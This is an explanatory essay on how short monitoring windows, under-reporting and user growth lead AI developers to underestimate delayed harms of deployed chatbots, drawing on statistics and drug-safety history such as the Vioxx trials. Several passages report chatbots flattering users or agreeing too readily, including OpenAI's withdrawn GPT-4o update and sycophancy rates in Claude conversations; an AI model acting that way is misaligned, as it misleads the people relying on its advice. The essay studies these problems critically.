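# How short feedback windows distort AI developers' beliefs about the harms of deployed models

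## What do AI developers see after a model is released, and when does the record stop?

Developers of AI chatbots test a model before they release it and keep watching it afterwards, which engineers call post-deployment monitoring. They mostly see users' ratings, complaints and transcripts, and whether users come back the next day. Most of this information arrives within minutes or weeks of use, but some effects of using a chatbot take far longer to appear. A developer whose data stop after six weeks cannot see a benefit or harm that takes a year to appear. Developers' beliefs about the harms of their models therefore depend partly on when their records end.

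Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in March how to cut her household costs. Among other things, it suggests dropping her home contents insurance. The answer is clear and friendly, so she clicks the thumbs-up button, and that evening she cancels the policy. The following April a pipe bursts, and she has to use her savings to replace nearly everything she owns. The developer has the conversation, the thumbs-up and usage statistics showing that she came back the next day and often after that. Her plumber and landlord have records of the burst pipe, but only her memory connects those records to the chatbot's advice. Unless she writes to the developer, mentions the flood in a later chat or tells a journalist, the advice will remain recorded as a success in the developer's data.

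Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about replacing table salt and switched to sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later, he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that his doctors learned of the chatbot only because he told them after his condition had improved. If he hadn't mentioned it, the hospital's record would have shown a poisoning without any reference to AI.

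*Latency* is the time from the use of a model until a resulting harm or benefit appears. For example, sun exposure can cause sunburn within hours and contribute to skin cancer decades later. *Reporting delay* is the further time until the effect enters the developer's records or a public record. The *feedback horizon* is the time from a person's use of a model to the last moment at which the developer's data could include an effect of that use. The data will miss an effect if its latency and reporting delay together exceed the horizon. The horizon differs between users. If a developer closes a data set on 30 June, a person who used the model on 1 January has a horizon of about six months, and a person who used it on 29 June has a horizon of one day.

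Statisticians distinguish two ways in which an effect can fall outside the data. *Right-censoring* means that observation of a person ends before anyone knows whether the effect will occur. A librarian who checks her loans register on 31 December knows which books are still out and since when, but not whether they will ever come back. *Truncation* means that cases outside the window never enter the data, so nobody knows they exist. If the librarian had no register and saw only the trolley of returned books, she could not even count the ones still out. A developer's account database is like the register, since it includes users with no harm noted so far, while a collection of incident reports is like the trolley. An analyst who knows how long each person was under observation can allow for the unfinished part, but truncated data contain no list of people to make that allowance for.

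### The signals and their time windows

| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it | How long after use it can register an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Satisfaction with one reply | Users who choose to click | Usually minutes, while the chat is open |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two answers a user likes better | Users who see both answers | The moment of choosing |
| A/B test | Differences in ratings and behaviour between two versions | Randomly chosen users, mostly without any effort on their part | Until the test ends |
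| Return visits | Whether an account is still in use | Every account holder, automatically | As long as the account exists |
| User reports | Problems that a user notices and blames on the model | Users who know where to write | No fixed limit |
| Incident logs | Harms that somebody has made public | Journalists, researchers, users, companies | No fixed limit |
| Automated transcript analysis | What users asked and what the model answered | Software that reads stored chats | To the end of the chat, or longer if later chats remain linked to the same person |

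Users rarely give thumbs ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, sampled 372 users and about 36,000 turns of conversation. It found ratings on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of the conversations. Side-by-side comparisons record only which answer the rater preferred, so if both answers recommend cancelling an insurance policy, the result doesn't show whether that advice was good.

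A/B tests give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what they do. Because users are assigned by chance, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to the version rather than to the kind of people using it. But the tests can only detect effects that appear in their measurements during the period those measurements cover. In May 2025, OpenAI listed the measurements for its small-scale tests as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Frequent updates also leave little room for long tests. Willison (2025) noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, had gone through five major updates within a year, or about one every ten weeks. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on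 short-term feedback".

Of the signals that need no effort from the user, return visits cover the longest period. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) names daily, weekly and monthly return as signs that the product is useful enough to come back to. The same post adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both statements are reasonable, but together they make return rates hard to interpret. By this measure, the woman in the example would have counted as a satisfied regular user for thirteen months. OpenAI also wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and not only whether people liked an answer in the moment, but the post describes no method.

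User reports and incident logs have no built-in deadline, but they depend on someone connecting a harm to the model and reporting it. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that model providers offer email addresses, forms and community portals but few incentives to use them, and typically don't publish summaries of the reports they receive. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe practitioners' views of these channels in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, for which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. One participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people answer them. Another described incidents as "so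 dependent on news coverage". The law requires companies to file some reports, but most entries in the public databases begin with someone noticing an incident. A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may give none of them a reason to report it, a difficulty that Rao and colleagues cite from earlier work on incident databases.

Automated transcript analysis does not depend on volunteers, because software can read the chats of people who never rate or report anything. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has such a tool, called Clio. Rao and colleagues cite its makers' caution that the tool cannot settle what users intended and that chat data do not directly show the full effects on society. For example, Anthropic's 2026 analysis of personal guidance found sycophancy, meaning that the model flattered users or agreed with them too readily, in 38% of conversations about spirituality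 and 25% of those about relationships, figures that Willison quotes. These percentages describe what Claude wrote. The transcripts show whether a marriage later suffered only if the user returns and tells the chatbot. Some users surely do return to report harm, with messages such as "I cancelled my insurance as you suggested, and now my flat is flooded", and software could find these. Of everything in the table, transcript analysis probably offers the best chance of catching slow harms without asking people directly, provided that somebody searches for such messages.

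Most of these signals also depend on the developer running the product. Many people use a model through another company's application, which connects to it through a software interface (API). The developer then learns how people use the model only if that company monitors its users and shares the information. Developers may not get even this information about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A workshop participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

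### What ends the record

Storage rules limit how far back developers can look, but ordinary consumer chats can be kept for months or years. OpenAI keeps regular chats until the user or a workspace policy deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats last up to 30 days. For a time, a court order in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times required it to keep deleted chats as well. Google deletes Gemini app chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, though users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It deletes temporary chats after 72 hours. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my data?* that it erases deleted consumer chats within 30 days, but keeps data attached to thumbs ratings for five years and chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two. For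 business customers who use the API, Anthropic's standard period is 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*

Several of these periods are longer than thirteen months, so if the woman left the default settings alone, OpenAI and Google would still have her March conversation the following April. But some of the longest-lived copies are no longer linked to a person. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years in de-identified form if users allow training on them, and Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Until a user deletes their account, Google also keeps data such as how often they use Gemini, but that doesn't show what happened to them. Retention limits have already constrained research. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, had to trace changes over time in chats that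 users had rated thumbs up or down, a self-selected subset, because ordinary chats were not kept long enough.

Even when developers have the data to follow a person over time, they mostly monitor single replies, conversations or incidents. A system that scores each chat separately can score the March chat as helpful and a chat thirteen months later as distressed, without ever connecting the two. Rao and colleagues list the overhead of tracking the same thing over time as a barrier, because it requires extra logging and a longer observation window. They also cite an earlier paper on AI agents for the view that long-term tracking may be necessary to find "delayed and diffuse impacts". They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. None of these is defined by how late an effect appears, and the report leaves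 open how often monitoring should happen. Its material consists of workshop notes and passages from papers, which are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but can't show how many harms go unseen. The report also counts privacy among the barriers to monitoring, and this is a serious reason not to track people, since following someone for a year means holding identifiable records of their private conversations for that long.

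A developer's record of a user stops when the user leaves. *WaLLM* (2025) reports that in a trial of a WhatsApp chatbot with 96 users, 17 used it only once and 8 became regular users. One small trial isn't enough to estimate the rate for ChatGPT. The same problem occurs in medicine, where it is called *loss to follow-up*: people under observation drop out of the data before their outcome is known. A user who stops may have solved their problem, moved to a rival product or come to harm, and the log looks the same in each case.

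### When the model itself disappears

Developers also replace the models they are trying to learn about. All four Gemini 1.5 versions that Google lists as retired lasted exactly one year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as leaving the API in August 2026, exactly one year after the date in its name, while Claude 3 Haiku lasted a little over two years. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available API models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Models can leave ChatGPT sooner. GPT-5.1, whose API version is dated November 2025, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

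GPT-4o was available for a long time by these standards. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days after protests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI removed it for the last time on 13 February 2026, when, by the company's count, 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

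That February came 21 months after the model's release. A harm that takes two years to appear could not have shown up before May 2026, even in someone who took the model's advice on its first day. If the harm takes one year, anyone who took the advice in the last 12 of those 21 months, after mid-February 2025, would suffer it only after the model was gone. Users were also exposed to different versions of the model, which had five major updates in its first year alone. OpenAI also moved existing GPT-4o conversations to versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so several models may have contributed to a harm that builds up over one long conversation.

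Developers can still study a model's former users after retiring it. OpenAI could survey former GPT-4o users in 2027, and the dated API versions of the model stay available until 14 January of that year, although ChatGPT ran a customised version. But a finding that arrives after retirement is too late to change the model for its users, and it applies to the successor only so far as the successor behaves in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies", and it has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the long term.

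Feedback that arrives quickly can more easily shape the next model. Paying users told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that this feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". Both models were in use before GPT-4o's last users had been without it for a month.

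## How much can a short observation window miss, and in which direction?

For an effect of a model to enter the developer's records, two things have to happen. The effect must appear before the feedback horizon ends, and somebody must then recognise it as an effect of the model and report it. *Coverage*, written q, is the share of all eventual effects for which both happen. If F(h) is the share of effects that appear within a horizon of length h, and r is the share of those that people recognise and report, then

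q = F(h) × r

Suppose 20% of the harms from some kind of bad advice appear within six months, and people report one in ten of those. Coverage is then 2%, so the developer misses 98 of every 100 harms. F(h) is an average over users, because their horizons differ. Reporting delay lowers r, since some reports arrive after the record closes.

The obstacle to recording the case of the woman who cancelled her home insurance is F(h) if the data set closes after six months and r if it stays open for three years.

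The two factors also affect each other. Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset* that people are less likely to report a drug reaction if it begins after the treatment has ended. If the same is true of chatbots, a developer that doubles its window gains less than F(h) suggests, because the effects that begin in the added time are the ones people find hardest to trace back to a conversation.

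Better reporting channels raise r but don't change F(h). *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts social media posts about AI harms. It can pick up a problem as soon as people post about it, much faster than waiting for press coverage or for experts to revise a list of known harms, but it can't detect harms that haven't happened yet. This limit hardly matters for harms that appear quickly. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* notes that many adverse effects of medicines appear fairly soon after a patient starts taking them. If a chatbot's harms also appear soon after people start using it, F(h) is close to 1 and coverage depends almost entirely on r.

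### One million users and no reports

In a hypothetical case, a model has 1,000,000 users and will eventually harm 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people. Five of these harms (5%) appear within the developer's observation window. People recognise and report 10% of those, so the developer should expect an average of 0.5 reports. Coverage, the share of eventual harms reported to the developer from that window, is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

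When many people each have a small, independent chance of producing a report, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting none is e raised to minus the expected number. Here 100 people are harmed and the expected number of reports is 0.5, so the chance of getting none is e^(-0.5), or about 61%.

A developer who has received no reports can use what statisticians call the *rule of three* to put an upper limit on the rate of harm. If an event has probability p for each person, the chance of seeing it in none of n people is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. With a million users and no reports, the limit is 3 per million. The true rate in the example is 100 per million, about 33 times the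 limit.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that the developer would have learned of every event among the n people. With coverage of 0.5%, a million users provide only as much information as 5,000 people whose harms would all have been seen. The rule then gives an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 600 per million. The true rate does lie below this limit, although the limit is six times as high.

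Medical researchers know about this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions of any study that found no adverse events, namely how thorough its detection methods were, and how many patients it followed and for how long. These questions correspond to r, n and F(h). According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to the patients studied in a trial, and regulatory guidance advises them not to estimate how common a side effect is from reports that doctors and patients submit voluntarily.

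Low values of r can produce zeros even when latency plays little part. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year. Bradshaw and Blei (2024) analysed 11,369 of these annual records in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*. 42% of the records show no assaults, including some from colleges with as many as 36,000 students. Their model starts from a rate of about 4 assaults per 1,000 students a year, based on a national crime survey. At that rate, a college of 36,000 would have nearly 150 a year. Few people would take a zero from such a college as evidence that its campus is safe, because it is well known that victims often don't report.

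Developers can learn of some faults even when few affected users report them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) credits unstructured user feedback with exposing a personality problem in ChatGPT, and says the problem was serious and widespread enough for people to catch it without a formal reporting system. If ten million people can see a fault on the day it appears, and one in 10,000 of them complains, the developer gets 1,000 complaints. A lack of complaints would therefore be strong evidence against that kind of fault, but it is very little evidence against one that takes two years to appear and looks like ordinary bad luck.

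### Why a growing user base makes it worse

When a product grows quickly, most of the people who have ever used it started recently, and slow harms have not had time to affect them. Suppose the number of new users rises by 50% a year and a certain harm always appears exactly two years after a person starts. Only people who started at least two years ago can have suffered it yet, and they make up 1/1.5², or 44%, of everyone who has ever started. So only 44% of the harms that these users will eventually suffer have appeared, even if the developer tracks every user indefinitely and records every harm.

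Real latencies vary from person to person. The general formula for the share that has appeared so far is

share = average of exp(−g × latency)

where the average runs over all the latencies and g is the continuous growth rate (for 50% a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405). Each term is the fraction of users who started long enough ago for an effect with that latency to have reached them. The result is the F(h) of the coverage formula, averaged over a growing population.

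| Growth in new users per year | Latency 6 months | Latency 1 year | Latency 2 years | Latency 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 83% | 69% | 40% |
| 50% | 82% | 67% | 44% | 13% |
| 100% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Waiting longer helps less when the number of new users is growing. If a product gains the same number of new users every year, half of the harms that take two years to appear will have appeared after four years, and 80% after ten. If the number of new users grows by 50% a year, the figures are 31% and 43%, and the share never rises above 44% while that growth lasts. Each year, as harms appear among earlier users, a larger group of new users joins whose harms have not yet appeared.

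Chatbots have grown at about this pace. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in October 2025, and a year later it reported 1.2 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). That is growth of up to 50%. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* that Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in about ten months. These figures are for active users, but the formula uses the number of people who start, which could be growing faster or slower. Growth this fast also can't last long, because the world's population is only about eight billion. When growth slows, delayed harms from the years of fast growth rise relative to the number of users, so the measured harm rate rises even if the models are no worse than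 before.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where the same problem arises with deaths. Early in an outbreak, most patients have only just fallen ill, so dividing deaths by cases makes the disease look milder than it is. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which cases double every two weeks and deaths are reported three weeks after cases. The ratio of deaths to cases is then too low by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8.

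Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the correction on Hong Kong's 2003 SARS outbreak. They assumed that the delay from first symptoms to death followed an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and a few are very long. This simplifies the average in the formula to 1/(1 + gT), where T is the mean delay. (For chatbot harms with a mean latency of two years and 50% growth, this gives 55%, more than the 44% for a fixed delay, because some harms appear early.) Using only the data up to 27 March and a mean delay of 35.9 days, they estimated that 18.1% of patients would die, with a margin of error from 10.5% to 28.1%; the final figure was 17.2%.

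Nishiura and colleagues also calculated how high the risk of death could be when no deaths had been recorded. By 21 April 2009, the United States had 42 confirmed cases of the new H1N1 influenza in their data and no deaths. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk of death at about 7%. After allowing for the epidemic's growth and an average of nine days between symptoms and death, they put it at 21.2%. By their formula, the 42 patients provided only as much information as about 13 whose illness had run its course. Ten days later, with two deaths among 399 cases, their best estimate of the risk was 1.2%, far below the earlier limit, though that limit was still correct given what anyone could know on 21 April. Epidemiologists knew from earlier outbreaks roughly how long the disease takes to kill, but AI developers mostly lack such knowledge about the harms of their models.

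Growth and short windows also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally harmful, but 40% of the older model's eventual harms have appeared and only 10% of the newer model's. If people report the same fraction of the harms that have appeared for both, the older model gets four times as many reports per user, and its replacement looks much safer. Developers who retire models after a year or two, as the large ones do, will often make this kind of comparison.

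### Which way the error runs

Mistaken reports aside, a developer who records only a fraction q of a model's harms and treats them as the total will underestimate their number. But a short window can also miss benefits, so the developer may misjudge in either direction whether the model does people more good than harm.

A developer who counts only the effects seen so far misjudges the total by the net effect still to come. The developer is too optimistic if the later effects are harmful on balance and too pessimistic if they are beneficial, regardless of what has already happened.

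Developers may instead assume that the following months will resemble the first. The error then depends on how the later effects compare with the assumed ones. The table shows both methods for four invented products. The developer sees only the first month of a year, and the numbers are points of benefit (plus) or harm (minus) to an average user.

| Time profile | Month 1 | Months 2 to 12 | True total | Error from counting month 1 only | Error from assuming every month is like month 1 |
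|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early benefit, late harm | +2 | −8 | −6 | +8, too optimistic | +30, too optimistic |
| Early cost, late benefit | −2 | +8 | +6 | −8, too pessimistic | −30, too pessimistic |
| Harm that fades | −2 | −3 | −5 | +3, too optimistic | −19, too pessimistic |
| Benefit that fades | +2 | +3 | +5 | −3, too pessimistic | +19, too optimistic |

The insurance tip fits the first profile, because it saves money every month until the flood. A developer who judges it before then gets even the sign of the total effect wrong. An example of the second might be a programming tutor that makes students find their own mistakes. Students complain for the first month but write better code by the end of the year. A developer who judged both after one month would keep the tip and drop the tutor.

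In the other two profiles the early sign is correct, and the direction of the error depends on how the developer estimates the total. For example, a redesign that moves all the familiar buttons makes users lose time every day until they get used to it. A developer who counts only the first month's lost hours misses those lost in the second and third. One who multiplies the first month by twelve greatly overestimates the harm and may cancel a change that people would soon have stopped noticing. A chatbot whose jokes are funny for three weeks gives the opposite errors. The same early data can therefore make one developer too hopeful and another too gloomy, so short windows don't always make a product look better than it is.

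Excluding unfinished cases can replace one bias with another, because the remaining cases overrepresent whichever outcome comes faster. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019) show this in *Estimation in emerging epidemics* with figures from the West African Ebola epidemic. Patients who died did so about 9 days after their first symptoms, while survivors took about 17 days to recover. With cases doubling every 20 days, dividing deaths by all known cases makes the death rate about 24% too low. Dividing deaths by finished cases only, for a disease that kills 70% of patients, makes it about 5% too high, because deaths happen sooner than recoveries. A developer who surveyed only users whose problem was "resolved" would introduce the same kind of bias. If good outcomes take a week and bad ones take a year, nearly all the resolved cases will be good.

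### Two ways to read an empty file

Coverage also determines how much a developer should change its mind when no reports arrive. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model harms nobody and that it harms 1 user in 10,000. In the example above, a harmless model would certainly produce no reports, and the harmful one would produce none 61% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is harmless rises from 50% to 62%. If the developer forgets about coverage, it expects 100 reports from the harmful model and calculates the chance of none as e^(-100). It then concludes with near certainty that the model is harmless, although no evidence of this sort could justify that much confidence.

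Real harm rates can take any value, so a fuller version needs a whole range of possibilities. Bayesians describe their starting beliefs by a *prior* distribution and update it with data to get a *posterior*. For rates of rare events, a convenient prior is the Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. When x reports arrive from N users and follow a Poisson distribution, the update takes one line:

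- A naive Bayesian, who counts silence as safety, replaces a with a + x and b with b + N.
- A Bayesian who models coverage replaces a with a + x and b with b + qN.

In both versions, b works like a number of fully observed people. The only difference is that the second Bayesian counts each user as a fraction q of a fully observed person.

Both start with a = 1 and b = 2,000, which gives an expected harm rate of 500 per million but leaves it highly uncertain. The true rate is again 100 per million and coverage is 0.5%. For the larger user numbers, the table uses the expected number of reports as the number received.

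| Users | Reports | Naive estimate, per million | Estimate with coverage, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 500 | 500 |
| 1 million | 0 | 1.0 | 143 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.0 | 286 |
| 10 million | 5 | 0.6 | 115 |
| 100 million | 50 | 0.5 | 102 |

After a million users and no reports, the Bayesian who models coverage is still very unsure, with 95% of the probability on harm rates below 428 per million and about half on rates above the true value of 100. The naive Bayesian puts 95% of the probability below 3 per million and gives the true value practically no chance. As users and reports accumulate, the estimate that models coverage approaches 100 per million, while the naive estimate approaches 0.5 per million, the true rate of reports. More data makes the naive Bayesian more certain of this estimate instead of correcting it, because the naive model treats the rate of reports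 as the rate of harm.

More users help the careful Bayesian only if q is reasonably far from zero. Suppose that a harm usually takes decades, so that only one case in 100,000 has appeared, and that people report 1% of those. Coverage (q) is then one in ten million, and a billion users provide as much evidence as 100 fully observed people. After a billion users and no reports, the estimate falls only from 500 per million to 476. If q is exactly zero, the posterior is identical to the prior however many people use the product, so the lack of reports from a billion users is no evidence that the harm is rare.

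All this assumes that the developer knows q, and usually it doesn't. A Bayesian who believes that coverage is 50% when it is really 0.5% will be misled almost as badly as the naive one. Reports alone can't reveal the error, because their number depends only on the product of the harm rate and the coverage. The same number of reports can come from a common harm that people seldom report or a rarer one that they report often. Bradshaw and Blei faced this ambiguity in the number of assaults that colleges recorded, which rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. The rise could mean that assaults had become more common or that victims had become more willing to come forward. They also cite earlier work showing that priors that contain almost no information can make the expected number of events infinite.

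Suppose a developer has enough users to measure its report rate precisely, at 0.5 per million. If the share of harms that get reported could be anything from 0.05% to 5%, the harm rate could be anything from 10 to 1,000 per million. Data from another billion users would not narrow that hundredfold range, so the developer should remain that uncertain about the harm rate.

A developer would struggle to learn F(h) from the dates in the reports it has. Drug-safety researchers have tried this, with discouraging results. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) examined 64 French reports of lymphoma in patients who had taken a group of anti-inflammatory drugs. Such reports are truncated, since they leave out patients whose lymphoma has not yet appeared. A method that ignores truncation put the average delay before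 onset at 135 weeks. When the analysis allowed for truncation, the estimate depended on the shape assumed for the distribution of delays. One shape gave an average of 193 weeks and implied that 98% of cases would appear within about ten years, the longest window in the data. Another gave 581 weeks and 60%. The first shape fitted the reports better, but reports from inside a window cannot show how many cases lie beyond it. In the paper's simulations, the error of the method that ignores truncation was about the same with 500 cases as with 100.

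Information about coverage therefore has to come from somewhere else. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) names two sources: a set of observations known to be complete, or well-founded prior knowledge. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) finds that estimation succeeds if the analyst supplies enough outside information, such as a national reporting rate. Bradshaw and Blei used the national crime survey, which asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. The outside study can be much smaller than the user base. If a developer followed 5,000 randomly chosen users until every harm had appeared, and found every one, it would learn as much about the harm rate as from the million users in the example.

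## What has medicine learned from follow-up that ended too early?

Researchers running a clinical trial are better placed to detect harm than anyone who waits for reports of it, because they record who received the treatment, compare those people with a similar group who did not, and check on everyone at set visits. Even so, they sometimes end follow-up too soon, and this has hidden both harms and benefits.

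The best-known example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) reports that about 20 million Americans took it, and cites an estimate from *The Lancet* that the drug gave 88,000 of them heart attacks and that 38,000 of those people died. The trial data poorly support Merck's claim that the danger began only after 18 months of daily use, which would make Vioxx a simple case of a harm that takes a long time to appear.

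### Vioxx and the stomach trial

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause ulcers and internal bleeding. Merck hoped that rofecoxib would be gentler on the stomach and compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results. Over a median of nine months, patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one person followed for one year), and patients on naproxen had 4.5. However, 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

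The VIGOR paper described the difference in heart attacks as a lower rate on naproxen and suggested that naproxen protects the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, Berman (2021) severely criticizes everyone involved and objects that the paper offered no evidence that naproxen was protective. Berman also points to a graph in the data Merck sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The risk of a cardiovascular event was 2.37 times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen, and the curves for the two drugs began to separate after three or four months.

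In VIGOR, the cut-off for counting heart attacks also came about a month before the cut-off for stomach events. According to *Timeline*, the trial's safety panel learned in November 1999 that 79 of about 4,000 rofecoxib patients had had serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. The panel asked for a plan to analyse these cases, and its chairman and Merck eventually agreed to include heart problems reported by 10 February 2000. The methods section of the published paper does not mention separate dates. Three more patients, all on rofecoxib, had heart attacks that missed the earlier cut-off.

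In *Expression of Concern* (2005), Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors at the journal that had published VIGOR, added the three cases back. The count went from 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen to 20 and 4, and the relative risk (the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) rose from 4.25 to 5.00. The rate on rofecoxib barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74 per 100 patient-years. The relative risk rose because patients on naproxen had no heart attacks in the added weeks. The three cases mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, among whom the VIGOR paper had reported no significant difference. Their count went from 9 and 4 to 12 and 4, but the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.91 to 12.78, so chance could still explain the difference.

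An internal memo shows that at least two of the paper's authors knew of the three heart attacks by 5 July 2000, more than four months before publication. The VIGOR authors replied in 2006 that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The editors answered that the date appeared to have been chosen shortly before the trial ended. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the authors, told Pharmaceutical Executive in *Thought Leader* (2006) that the investigators outside Merck heard about the additional events only six months after publication. Part of the problem was therefore disclosure, which a longer trial would not have fixed. The unequal cut-off dates were a separate fault, because counting a benefit for a month longer than a harm tilts the comparison towards the drug even if everyone involved is honest.

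The choice of follow-up period can also make a temporary benefit look lasting. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, a similar drug, that reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment. The researchers already had the full twelve months of data when they published, and those data showed no advantage over the older drugs.

### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib), compared the drug with a placebo. It tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent bowel polyps from returning, with 1,287 people on the drug and 1,299 on placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported confirmed thrombotic events, meaning heart attacks, strokes and other harm from blood clots, in 46 people on rofecoxib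 and 26 on placebo.

| What the analysis counted | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombotic events, months 0 to 18 | 22 | 20 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Thrombotic events, months 19 to 36 | 24 | 6 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Thrombotic events, whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| Heart attack, stroke or vascular death, whole trial | 34 | 18 | 2.06 (1.16 to 3.64) |
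| The same, with extended follow-up | 59 | 34 | 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) |

The 2005 paper stated that the added risk became apparent only after 18 months. That claim relied on a test of whether the ratio between the two groups' risks stayed constant over time, which gave P = 0.01, strong evidence of a change. The paper's methods specified the logarithm of time for this test, but the analysis used time itself. In June 2006, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that reported P = 0.07 for the specified test, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and deleted the statements about 18 months.

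The claim was also fragile because much of the apparent jump in relative risk came from a fall in the event rate on placebo. The paper's figures show that the placebo rate fell from 1.13 events per 100 patient-years in the first 18 months to 0.38 in the second 18 months, when the group had just six events. The rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71.

Withdrawing the claim did not prove that the risk began earlier. CBS News, in *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*, reported that the correction revealed a raised risk throughout treatment, but the correction's text does not go that far. The journal's statistical consultant, quoted in Physician's First Watch (2006), concluded only that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by the 18-month claim, and it had a lot of money at stake because many of the people suing it had taken the drug for less time.

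APPROVe's original analysis also excluded any event more than 14 days after a person's last dose. By the time the trial closed, 32% of the rofecoxib group had stopped treatment early, against 25% of the placebo group. Thirty-one people on rofecoxib and 8 on placebo stopped because of high or rising blood pressure. These people may well have been at higher risk than those who continued, but the analysis left out any heart attacks they had after the 14 days.

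Researchers later tried to follow every participant for at least a year after treatment. They obtained this information for 84% of them, and Baron and colleagues published the results in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). The difference between the last two rows of the table shows that 41 of the 93 heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths (44%) fell outside the original window. The relative risk did not change much over time. The data were consistent with a risk that rose early and lasted for about a year after people stopped treatment, although the increase in that final year was not statistically significant by itself. Baron and colleagues warned that the numbers were too small to show in detail when the risk began and ended (quoted in MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*).

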